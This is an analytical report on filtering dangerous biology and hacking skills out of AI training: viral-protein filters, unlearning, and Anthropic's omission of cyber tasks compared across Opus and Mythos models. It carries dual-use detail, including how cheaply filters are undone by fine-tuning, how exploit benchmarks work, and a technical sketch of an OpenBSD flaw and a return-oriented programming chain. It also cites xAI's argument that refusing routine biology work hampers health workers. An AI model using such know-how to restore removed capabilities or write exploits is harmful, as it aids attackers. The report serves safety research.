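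Removing viral proteins from the training data made the largest model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The unfiltered model improved a great deal as it grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, but the filtered model improved only about a third as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved as much as the unfiltered ones. The larger filtered models became slightly better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other when it folds. A developer interested only in human or plant proteins would lose nothing measurable by leaving out viral proteins.

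Filtering worsened predictions for viral proteins very unevenly. For the largest model, more than three quarters of the damage was to predictions for one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. Predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. This seems to be because the unfiltered model was good at predicting retroviruses and poor at most other viruses, so it had little ability to lose elsewhere. The result is disappointing as protection against the next pandemic, because the filter had the most effect on a family that the researchers didn't count among the pathogens of greatest concern and almost none on the influenza family, which has caused several pandemics.

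The filtering was also cheap to undo. The researchers fine-tuned their filtered models on the missing proteins and recovered the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive model to fine-tune, with 3 billion parameters, took between 12 and 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost less than $80. The missing sequences are mostly in public databases, already sorted by organism, so collecting data wouldn't be the obstacle for attackers that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on.

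A few features of the experiment may have made filtering look weaker than it is. The models trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped. ESM-2 is also worse at viruses than some other protein models, so filtering would probably take more ability away from those models. On the other hand, the researchers tested only one way of restoring the knowledge, and an easier one may exist. They trained just one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

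### What virologists lose

Virologists routinely predict viral mutations to anticipate new variants and to choose targets for vaccines and drugs. If the pattern in ESM-2 holds for other models, HIV researchers would lose the most from filtering.

A laboratory with a legitimate reason to study viruses could restore the lost ability with $80 of fine-tuning, so the filter would be only a minor nuisance, though the same low cost makes it a weak defence. Fine-tuning makes the model slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss is much smaller than the gain on viral ones. Developers could also filter out only the most dangerous viral families. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing some families did little harm to predictions for those that remained. The narrower filter would have a weaker overall effect.

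The loss is harder to confine with chatbots. Li and colleagues included viral vectors among the subjects they wanted models to forget. They acknowledged that this research has great benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but thought the general public would gain little from easy access to it. That may be true of most people, but it is less true of students or of doctors explaining a treatment, and a classifier can't predict from a web page who will eventually ask about its contents.

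Li and colleagues also tried removing this knowledge from finished models, which gives some idea of how closely it is tied to the rest of virology. According to TIME, one model's score on the dangerous biology questions fell from 76% to 31%, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 73% to 69%. But the model became significantly worse at ordinary virology and computer security. Unlearning is less precise than filtering, so a filter might do less harm, but both aim to remove the same knowledge, and much of what WMDP-Bio measures is virology.

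xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, argues that a model that refuses to help with routine biology makes it harder for health workers and monitoring programmes to detect outbreaks early. It says it takes this risk as seriously as the risk of helping an attacker. xAI was writing about refusals, but a model that never learned the biology would be even less help, because a developer can relax a refusal within a day but can't quickly replace missing knowledge.

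A company may be able to avoid this without a second model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use information in a prompt almost as well as the unfiltered model. A company that keeps its weights private could therefore connect the filtered model to a library of sensitive papers and open that library only to users it trusts, such as virologists. It would also have to keep the model from finding the same papers on the open web for other users. Nobody has shown how good such a model would be at research. Answering a question about an abstract is much easier than noticing, without being told where to look, that an experiment has gone wrong.

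### From small models to frontier models

The largest language model in these experiments was small, and weak even for its size. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Meta's slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B scored 72%. The researchers had stopped training once their model passed 50%, to save money for more experiments.

So far, filters have worked better on bigger models. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, the protein researchers found it for viruses, and Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The protein experiments suggest that this happens because, as models grow, unfiltered ones improve faster at the removed subject than filtered ones do, so the gap between them widens.

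But the trend could reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through the filter, or from a couple of examples in its prompt. When retrained, larger language models needed less data, relative to their original training, to recover what a filter had removed, while larger protein models needed more. Frontier models may be hundreds of times larger, so extrapolating either result to them would be unwise.

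Unlike the models in these experiments, frontier models also reason at length and use tools. Because much of biology is connected, a model that has read all the permitted parts might be able to work out some of what is missing. A multiple-choice test of facts would show little of this ability. It would also fail to detect when a model remembers the facts but can't use them.

The tests may also overstate how well the filters work for another reason. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filter partly on the papers that Li and colleagues had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, so it was especially good at removing the knowledge the test covers. Other dangerous knowledge may have survived. A partial filter also leaves much more knowledge in a stronger model. If a filter had removed half of GPT-4's margin over guessing on WMDP-Bio, GPT-4 would still have scored about 53%, roughly the same as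 O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates the Virology Capabilities Test as substantially more informative than question sets such as WMDP. The test is so hard that expert virologists with internet access average about 22% on questions in their own specialities. xAI lists both the test and WMDP in the documentation for its Grok 4.6 model. The small models in the filtering experiments would presumably fail the virology test with or without filtering, so researchers can't yet use it to study filters at this scale. A frontier developer could use it to study filters on larger models. The test would also measure some of the useful knowledge lost to the filter, because the practical virology that could help an attacker in the laboratory is also what a legitimate virologist would want from the model.

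General tests such as MMLU and questions about everyday common sense have the same limitation. They can rule out severe damage to a model, but not a small loss of the research-level chemistry and biology that companies now advertise, because the models in these experiments never had any. Chemistry may be the harder case. TIME reported that Li and colleagues didn't try to make their models forget dangerous chemistry, partly because it is too entangled with ordinary chemistry. Chen and colleagues included it in their filter but combined it with the other weapons, so their result doesn't show how filtering chemistry alone would affect a model.

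Some of the findings should carry over well to frontier models. Their training data contains a lot of code and mathematics that never mentions a pathogen, and no experiment found that a biology filter clearly harmed a model's ability in either. Filtering should also need little computing however large the model is, because a lightweight classifier can screen most of the data. A developer could therefore adopt a light filter with little risk to its products, but should expect it to remove only part of the danger.

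The effect of a filter broad enough to make a frontier model ignorant of dangerous biology is much less certain. Wei's explanation is the closest thing to evidence from a model of that size, and he gave no figures. He said such a filter would remove a great deal of useful science, which is consistent with the small experiments, where the damage grew as the filter covered more of the neighbouring subjects. The loss would mainly affect biologists, chemists and doctors, but its size in a frontier model is unknown.

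## How much hacking skill appears without being taught

Hacking is harder to leave out of a model's training than virology. A developer can remove virology papers, but a model may pick up hacking while learning to program. The cleanest test of how much it picks up would be to train two copies of a frontier model, one with hacking tasks and one without, and compare them. Anthropic's 2026 releases allow a rougher comparison. The company says it kept cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8, released in May, and Opus 5, released in July. In June it released Mythos 5, then its best model at hacking. If Opus 5 hacks better than Opus 4.8, it gained that skill as a by-product of other training. The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may show how much leaving out cyber tasks limited Opus 5's hacking ability.

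### What Anthropic has said about each model's training

Anthropic is less definite about the Mythos models than about the two Opus models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the earlier Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities. A company could truthfully say this about a model that had practised some security tasks, as long as it wasn't aiming for exploits as advanced as the ones the model now writes.

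Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5 doesn't mention cyber training. The model's system card lists its training data as web pages, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, in almost the same words as the card for Opus 5.

So two of the models compared had no hacking tasks in training, and the third, Mythos 5, may or may not have had them. If Mythos 5 did practise hacking, some of its lead over Opus 5 probably comes from that practice. If it didn't, the lead comes from something else, such as size, and even Mythos 5's skill is a by-product. In both cases, Opus 5's skill is evidence of what a model can learn without hacking tasks.

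### Four tests of finding and exploiting flaws

Anthropic ran all four tests with the safety classifiers off. The scores therefore measure what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary user could get from them.

Scores on **OSS-Fuzz**, an internal test, run from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for taking over what the program does next. The model receives about 830 targets from 228 open-source projects, each an entry point where testers can feed input into a program. The software is fully patched, and the model gets no hint about where a flaw might be. Opus 4.8 caused at least a crash on 38.5% of the targets, Opus 5 on 79.4% and Mythos 5 on 80.0%. Opus 4.8 never reached the top score, while Opus 5 reached it on 4 targets and Mythos 5 on 13.

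The system card for Mythos 5 gives Opus 4.8 a much higher figure, 61.5%. This appears to be a mistake, since Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reports 61.5% as the share of targets on which the model scored zero.

**ExploitBench** tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has to build an exploit while V8's usual protections are switched on. It can earn up to 16 flags, from reaching the flawed code to running any code it likes. A program checks each flag under several random memory layouts, so a model can't pass by hard-coding an address that happened to work once.

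Each model made five attempts at each flaw in two modes. In one mode, the attempt ended when the model stopped, while in the other, the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. In the second mode, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 flags, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80. Across both modes, each model made 410 attempts. Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99 and Mythos 5 produced 132.

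The **Firefox 147** test also starts from known flaws. Opus 4.6, an older model, had found crashes in that version of the browser, and Anthropic and Mozilla sorted them into 50 categories. The model under test receives the crashes and has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. It attacks only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that would contain an attack on the full browser. A complete exploit scores 1, and control of a register, which holds a value the processor is working on, scores 0.5.

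In 250 attempts each, Opus 4.8 wrote 22 working exploits, Opus 5 wrote 131 and Mythos 5 wrote 221. The models were much closer on partial success. Opus 4.8 got at least as far as a register in 68.8% of attempts, Opus 5 in 87.2% and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. Of the attempts that got that far, 13% of Opus 4.8's produced a working exploit, compared with 60% of Opus 5's and 98% of Mythos 5's.

The test gives the model the crashes, so the partial scores are better evidence of skill at the early steps of an exploit than of skill at finding vulnerabilities, which Anthropic takes them to measure. The 131 working exploits may include many attacks on the same flaw, because the model can look through all the crashes and pick a promising one. A model that learns to recognise one good flaw could therefore improve its score suddenly.

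**CyScenarioBench**, from the AI security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated organisation. The organisation has realistic systems, monitoring that responds to intrusions, and simulated employees, some more careful than others. The model has to choose a route, complete steps that depend on one another, and recover when something goes wrong. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents, writes them from scratch and keeps them private, so a model can't have read the answers. Anthropic used nine of the challenges. Opus 4.8 solved 24.4% on average, Opus 5 solved 33.7% and Mythos 5 solved 47.0%.

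### The share of the gap that Opus 5 closed

These tests use different units, but a simple ratio makes them comparable:

share closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

A share of 0% would mean that Opus 5 was no better than Opus 4.8, and 100% would mean that it matched Mythos 5. For working Firefox exploits, Opus 5 scored 52.4 − 8.8 = 43.6 points higher than Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 scored 88.4 − 8.8 = 79.6 points higher. The share is therefore 43.6 / 79.6 ≈ 55%.

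| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, a crash or better | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, mean flags out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| Firefox 147, partial control or better | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
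| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at causing crashes and came close on the early steps of an exploit, but it was well behind at finishing exploits and running whole operations. The same pattern appears within each of the three tests that have both a partial and a complete score. If Mythos 5's lead comes from hacking practice, then leaving out that practice made Opus 5 much worse at exploiting flaws but barely worse at finding them.

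The gain over Opus 4.8 is just as important, and it doesn't depend on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Neither Opus model was trained on hacking tasks, they came out less than two months apart, and they cost users the same, but complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. By the end of July, a model trained without hacking tasks could write serious exploits, though tests of Opus 4.8 in May might have suggested otherwise.

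The 99% for finding flaws is less impressive than it looks, because OSS-Fuzz may be too easy to show differences between the best models. Mythos Preview crashed 76.7% of targets. Mythos 5.1, released in September, crashed 78.7%, slightly fewer than Opus 5, although Anthropic found it much better than Opus 5 at exploits. Four models of very different attacking ability all scored between 76% and 80%, which suggests that hardly any current model can crash the remaining targets.

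Epoch AI describes the same problem in an earlier comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. Scores on several of the first tests were close to the maximum, which hid a large difference in the models' ability to write exploits. Mythos 5 could likewise be better than Opus 5 at finding the most obscure flaws without OSS-Fuzz showing it. But a ceiling on scores can't explain why Opus 5 crashed twice as many targets as Opus 4.8, so a great deal of skill at finding flaws clearly appeared without training on hacking tasks.

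The shares also depend on which model is used as the upper end of the comparison. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working Firefox exploit in 98% of attempts and averaged 12.61 flags on ExploitBench. Opus 5 closed 49% of the gap to Mythos 5.1 on Firefox exploits and 65% on flags.

### Why a model might learn to find flaws first

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements. They argue that the same improvements that make a model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

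Mythos Preview used ordinary programming skill to find a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked that the end of a reported range was sensible but didn't check the start, which was normally harmless. The model found that one unusual report could make the program delete the only gap in the list and then try to attach a new one to the deleted entry.

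For that to happen, the start of the range would have to be both below one number and above another, larger one, which looks impossible. But OpenBSD stores these numbers in 32 bits, and a start far enough away makes the subtraction overflow, so both comparisons come out true. The computer then crashes. Finding this took careful reading, arithmetic and a willingness to question whether the case was really impossible, all of which a good programmer also needs to find ordinary bugs.

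Finishing an exploit takes more specialised knowledge. Mythos Preview used a flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, to gain full control through return-oriented programming, a technique Ben Moshe had wanted to leave out of training. It split a chain of 20 code fragments across several network packets. In another case, it found a way to corrupt memory in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

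So it makes sense that a model would learn from general training to find flaws before it learns to exploit them. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5-Cyber is consistent with this, because the extra security training helped mainly with exploits.

According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to carry out the later steps, turning flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combining these into a complete attack. If leaving hacking out of training delays that ability, it delays the part of hacking that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

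### Does the remaining gap come from omission?

Mythos Preview wrote working Firefox exploits in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5, and reached the top score on 12 OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. If Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no explicit training in these skills either, the lack of hacking tasks in Opus 5's training can't be the whole reason it scored lower.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, which was not trained on hacking tasks, averaged 5.56 flags on ExploitBench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44, even though OpenAI had begun training its models to find vulnerabilities a few releases earlier. This is further evidence that hacking skill depends on more than security training, but it is weak because the two models differ in many other ways and training a model to find vulnerabilities may do little to help it exploit them.

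Model size is the most obvious other explanation. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, but it launched Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Mythos 5. Larger models cost more to run, so the Mythos models are probably larger than Opus 5, though a company can also charge more because a product is better.

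Anthropic says Opus 5 is also behind Mythos 5 in biology research, where it is weaker on long tasks that it has to carry out by itself. The two models scored about the same on the automated biology tests. This looks much like the pattern in hacking, where their results are similar on shorter problems but differ on long, difficult ones. A larger model might well have this advantage in both fields.

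In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes the model's weakness in both cyber offence and biological threats partly to Anthropic's avoidance of relevant training, though Anthropic has said this only about cyber tasks. A difference in size alone would not easily explain why Opus 5 falls so far behind the Mythos-class models at exploits, since it matches or beats them on many tests of coding and office work. Size and training probably both contribute, but the published scores can't separate their effects.

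Other differences make it uncertain how much of Opus 5's skill was really untaught:

- **Text about hacking.** Anthropic left out tasks but, as far as it has said, not text. Opus 5 may have read thousands of explanations of the techniques it uses, and a model trained on filtered text might do much worse.
- **Data from other models.** If a Mythos model wrote some of the machine-generated text in Opus 5's training data, Opus 5 could have absorbed habits useful in hacking, such as how to investigate a crash, from examples that nobody classed as cyber tasks.
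- **The meaning of "cyber tasks".** Anthropic hasn't published where it draws the line. Finding out why a program crashes is everyday work for a programmer and also the first step of many attacks. A coding model practises it constantly, so calling skill at causing crashes "untaught" is a bit generous.

Leaving out the hacking tasks reduced Opus 5's skill by less than the table suggests if Mythos 5's lead is partly due to its size. But if Opus 5 learned a lot from hacking text or from other models, a developer that also excluded those sources could limit hacking skill more than Anthropic did. The experiment tested only what happens when a developer leaves out the tasks and keeps nearly everything else. This is the easiest form of omission and the one a company is most likely to adopt, but it is much weaker than what Ben Moshe proposed.

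### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, concluded instead that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It had early versions of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks.

In these simulations, called cyber ranges, the model starts with a foothold inside the network and a goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. It must move from machine to machine by linking weaknesses together. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had already found significant improvement on such multi-step attacks.

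| Range | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", a company network | Completed 8 of 10 attempts | Completed 6 of 10 attempts |
| "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences | Best attempt reached step 22 of 23 | Best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system | Not completed | Not completed |

The difference between eight successes and six could easily be luck. On "Doing Life", Opus 5 had the best single attempt but averaged fewer steps than either Mythos model. On "Cooling Tower", it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was the only one of these models to finish that range, in 3 of 10 attempts. These results give no sign that Opus 5's lack of hacking tasks hurt its performance.

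These results are consistent with Anthropic's tests because the ranges require different skills. The institute builds them around weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker can exploit many of these with known methods and persistence, and developers deliberately train general models to persist at long tasks. Breaking the memory protections of a modern browser takes much more specialised skill.

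The CyScenarioBench result is harder to reconcile, since that benchmark also tests long operations and Mythos 5 was clearly ahead. Its monitoring responds to the attacker, whereas the institute's ranges only record suspicious activity. Mythos 5 may be better at operating when the monitoring responds. Nine challenges and three ranges may also be too few to rank two models that are fairly close.

Opus 5 without its safeguards might be about as useful as Mythos 5 to a criminal attacking a small company with poor security. The institute judged that both could attack such a network once inside. Leaving hacking out of training seems to protect well-maintained software, where an attacker needs a new exploit, more than badly maintained networks, which criminals can already break into with old ones.

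Anthropic judged that Opus 5 came close enough to Mythos 5 in some cases to need classifiers like those on Fable 5, so it didn't rely on leaving hacking out of training to make the model safe.

### Trying to weaken the skill, and using a smaller model

Anthropic had earlier gone further than leaving out tasks by trying to weaken Opus 4.7's cyber abilities, as Bathgate reported. It is hard to tell whether this worked, because Anthropic hasn't released results for a version it didn't try to weaken.

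Opus 4.7 was poor at writing exploits. It wrote a working Firefox exploit in 1.2% of attempts and averaged 3.66 flags on ExploitBench with prodding. But its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had exploited the Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, according to Carlini and colleagues. The effort to weaken this skill may have stopped it from growing, or there may have been little skill to weaken.

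Opus 4.7 also kept much of its ability to work with known flaws. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce a flaw from a description, it scored 73.1%, compared with 78.8% for Opus 4.8 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. On OSS-Fuzz, it reached 0.8 on three targets, while Opus 4.8 never exceeded 0.6, but Anthropic judged the two models roughly equal on that test.

Sonnet 5 is less capable in general than Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and it is also worse at hacking. It averaged 4.18 flags on ExploitBench, wrote no complete exploits, and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, a tenth of Opus 5's rate. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5's cyber skill, too, probably comes from general ability. Among the three models that Anthropic says it didn't train for hacking, attacking skill rises with general capability, from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, as the by-product explanation predicts. A developer can therefore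 limit hacking skill quite reliably by releasing a weaker model, but users then lose the stronger model's other advantages.

### How long the gap lasts

Opus 5, which was trained without hacking tasks, came out three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and matched it on some measures. It averaged slightly more flags on ExploitBench, 10.14 against 9.90, and caused crashes on slightly more OSS-Fuzz targets. It was still behind on finished exploits. Catching up on those takes longer than three and a half months, but the jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that it may not take very long.

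The best models at hacking kept improving. Five weeks after Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 produced 222 complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, more than twice as many as Opus 5. Anthropic still places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk categories, for models that need some human help to carry out large operations, but says it is getting closer to the higher one. So a general model can match the best models of a few months earlier without training on hacking tasks and still be well behind the current leader. Whether that gap is useful depends on how quickly defenders repair their software in the meantime.

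## Whether AI development would be slower

Test scores indicate fairly well how much general ability a model loses when its developer leaves out dangerous skills, and more roughly how much AI research would slow down. There is much less public information about the financial effects.

### Opus 5 beside Fable 5

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 compares the model's general ability with Fable 5's. The scores below are percentages, except on GDPval-AA, which uses a rating.

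| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix problems in real software projects | 69.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| DeepSWE | Complete long programming tasks | 59.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| FrontierCode | Write changes that a project could accept as they are | 46.5 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| FrontierBench | Do hard command-line work, often in science or engineering | 21.1 | 43.3 | 33.8 |
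| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 55.7 | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in dozens of subjects | 57.9 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business tasks from start to finish | 17.0 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| GDPval-AA | Do professional work | 1593 | 1861 | 1747 |

The card's summary gives scores for both models on 13 measures. Opus 5 leads on nine, and Fable 5 leads on the other four by less than a point each. Opus 5 is clearly behind on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, where it scored 59.8%, compared with 66.0% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5 also set a new high on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

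On at least one test, Fable 5's score probably understates its ability. In Anthropic's own run of FrontierBench, Opus 5 scored 44.4% and Fable 5 scored 33.7%. But safety classifiers interrupted 26% of Fable 5's attempts and only 4% of Opus 5's. When they flagged a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 took it over. If Fable 5's interrupted attempts did as well as Opus 4.8 usually does on this test (18.7%), its other attempts averaged about 39%. If every interrupted attempt failed, the others averaged about 45.5%, slightly more than Opus 5's score. The classifiers could therefore account for about half of Opus 5's lead or all of it, assuming the interrupted tasks were about as hard as the rest.

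OpenAI has trained models to find vulnerabilities since February 2026, but this doesn't seem to have given it a general lead in programming. Its GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 on DeepSWE with 72.7%, but scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro and 47.5% on FrontierCode, well below Opus 5 on both.

None of this comes from a controlled experiment, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Opus 5 would have scored a point or two higher with hacking tasks in its training. But the scores show that a model doesn't need such tasks to be among the best at coding and office work. Leaving them out of two models in a row also didn't stop progress, since Opus 5 scored ten points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and twice as high on FrontierBench.

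### Would practice in security improve ordinary programming?

To repair a security flaw, a model has to navigate unfamiliar code, run the program and check its own work. These skills should help with any kind of programming, so a model trained without security tasks might also be worse at other programming.

The strongest evidence for this comes from training models to repair vulnerabilities. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned public records of vulnerabilities into more than 1,000 exercises. Each contains a working copy of the flawed software, a complaint written as a user might write it, and tests that check whether the flaw is gone and the program still works. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on recorded solutions, and its score on a test of repairing flaws rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. The model also improved greatly on Terminal-Bench, which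 tests general command-line work.

In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to everyday programming. They removed a feature from a real software project and asked a model to write it again from a description. One set of tests checked that the feature worked, and a hidden set attacked it. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on solutions that had passed both sets, and it became much better at writing features that worked.

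Training unrelated to security can have similar effects. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports gains on six programming tests after reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues trained a model on 363 office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, web research and the like, but no programming. The model still got better at fixing software.

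Training a model on security text seems to help its programming less than training it on exercises. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Cisco made by training Foundation-Sec-8B, which had extra pretraining on security text, on a mixture of security, mathematics, coding and other exercises. The resulting model did about as well as Meta's general model of the same size on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

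| Study | Training | Programming test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Repairing vulnerabilities | Terminal-Bench | +18.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Writing features that resist attack | Features that work, average of two test sets | +19.7 |
| *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* | Ordinary coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +14.6 |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Office work | SWE-bench Pro | +5.8 |
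| Yang and colleagues | Security text and mixed exercises | HumanEval, compared with Meta's general model | −2.4, within the margin of error |

The gains aren't directly comparable, because the models and tests differ and a weak model has more room to improve. Qwen3-32B began at 12.5% on Terminal-Bench, whereas the model trained on ordinary coding already passed two thirds of the tasks on a later version of the test. Still, a developer that drops security tasks will normally replace them with other tasks. The loss is therefore the difference between what models learn from security tasks and what they learn from the replacements, and they evidently learn a great deal from ordinary coding tasks.

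The office experiment suggests why the subject may matter so little. After the training, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test of its code nearly doubled. The model also reread less and added fewer lines when making changes. Ritchie and colleagues think long tasks of any kind teach a model to keep track of its goal and check its results, although they didn't test this explanation by varying the length or structure of the tasks.

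The two large gains from security training are also weak evidence for teaching models to attack. In both cases the model learned to repair flaws or write safe code without being asked for an exploit. A developer could keep these tasks and drop the offensive ones. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model to write the same features without regard to security, so practice in writing features may explain most of the improvement.

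Capture-the-flag challenges are much closer to the training in dispute. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, Zhuo and colleagues trained models on 486 successful break-ins but tested them only on other break-in challenges. Two other security models, described in *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) and *RedSage* (2026), held up well on general knowledge and school mathematics, but neither paper's general tests included programming. Ovadia and colleagues mixed general exercises into the training and think this is why general ability didn't decline.

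Some evidence addresses the reverse question, whether training on programming improves hacking. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for software engineering, and found it worse at capture-the-flag hacking challenges than the model they had started from. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared several families of models and found that extra coding training sometimes improved performance on these challenges and sometimes seriously harmed it. If programming and hacking were one skill, coding training should have helped more reliably, so these results make it less likely that hacking practice matters much for programming ability. But narrow training can damage a small model in ways that wouldn't affect a frontier model, and Opus 5 clearly learned a lot of hacking from general training.

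Researchers could settle this by training two copies of a frontier model, one with hacking tasks and one with ordinary coding tasks instead. Until someone does that, the best guess is that the two would differ little in programming ability, and the copy without hacking tasks could even be better.

Models that have security knowledge still write insecure programs, which Ben Moshe's first critic feared would result from leaving that knowledge out. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from a company that trains models to find vulnerabilities, wrote a working feature in 84.4% of the Python tasks, but only 21.5% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests. This means only about a quarter of its working features were safe. Training aimed at secure code raised that share for the small Qwen model from about a sixth to a fifth. Developers who want safe code probably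 have to train models specifically to write it, whether or not they also train them to attack software.

### What losing a twelfth of the data would cost

Filtering reduces the amount of training text, while omitting tasks does not. O'Brien and colleagues' broadest filter for biological weapons removed about 8.5% of the documents. They replaced those documents and found little loss on general tests. A developer that had already used all the good text it could find might have no replacements.

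A rule published by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gives a rough idea of the damage. They trained hundreds of models and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *A* and *B* are constants, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

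If a filter removes 8.5% of the tokens, *D* becomes 0.915*D*. The last term is then multiplied by 0.915^−0.28, which increases it by about 2.5%, and the other two terms stay the same. For the researchers' best-known model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are roughly 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16. Raising the last one by 2.5% adds 0.004 to a total of about 1.94, or 0.2%. Epoch AI researchers later refitted the formula and got an exponent nearer 0.37, which would make the increase in the last term 3.3% instead of 2.5%.

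This calculation assumes that the deleted text is a random sample, so it overstates the loss in some subjects and understates it in others. Text about viruses teaches a model less about programming than the average page does, so the loss in programming should be smaller than the formula implies, and the loss in biology would be larger. The formula also doesn't account for the computing power saved by training on fewer tokens, which the developer could use for a larger model.

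A loss of 0.2% suggests that filtering would not noticeably slow general progress, although text prediction is only a proxy for what users want, especially now that so much ability comes from reinforcement learning. To slow progress noticeably, a filter would have to remove far more text than this one did, or text that matters far more than average.

### The pace of AI research

Anthropic tests how well its models do the engineering that goes into building their successors. One measure combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Each model did better than the other on some individual research tasks.

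| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level computing code | 449 times faster | 431 times faster |
| Speeding up language-model training, easier version | 68.5 times faster | 69.6 times faster |
| Speeding up language-model training, harder version | 14.2 times faster | 8.4 times faster |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 31.3 | 29.6 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 80.9% | 85.3% |
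| Forecasting, size of error (lower is better) | 5.68 | 4.51 |

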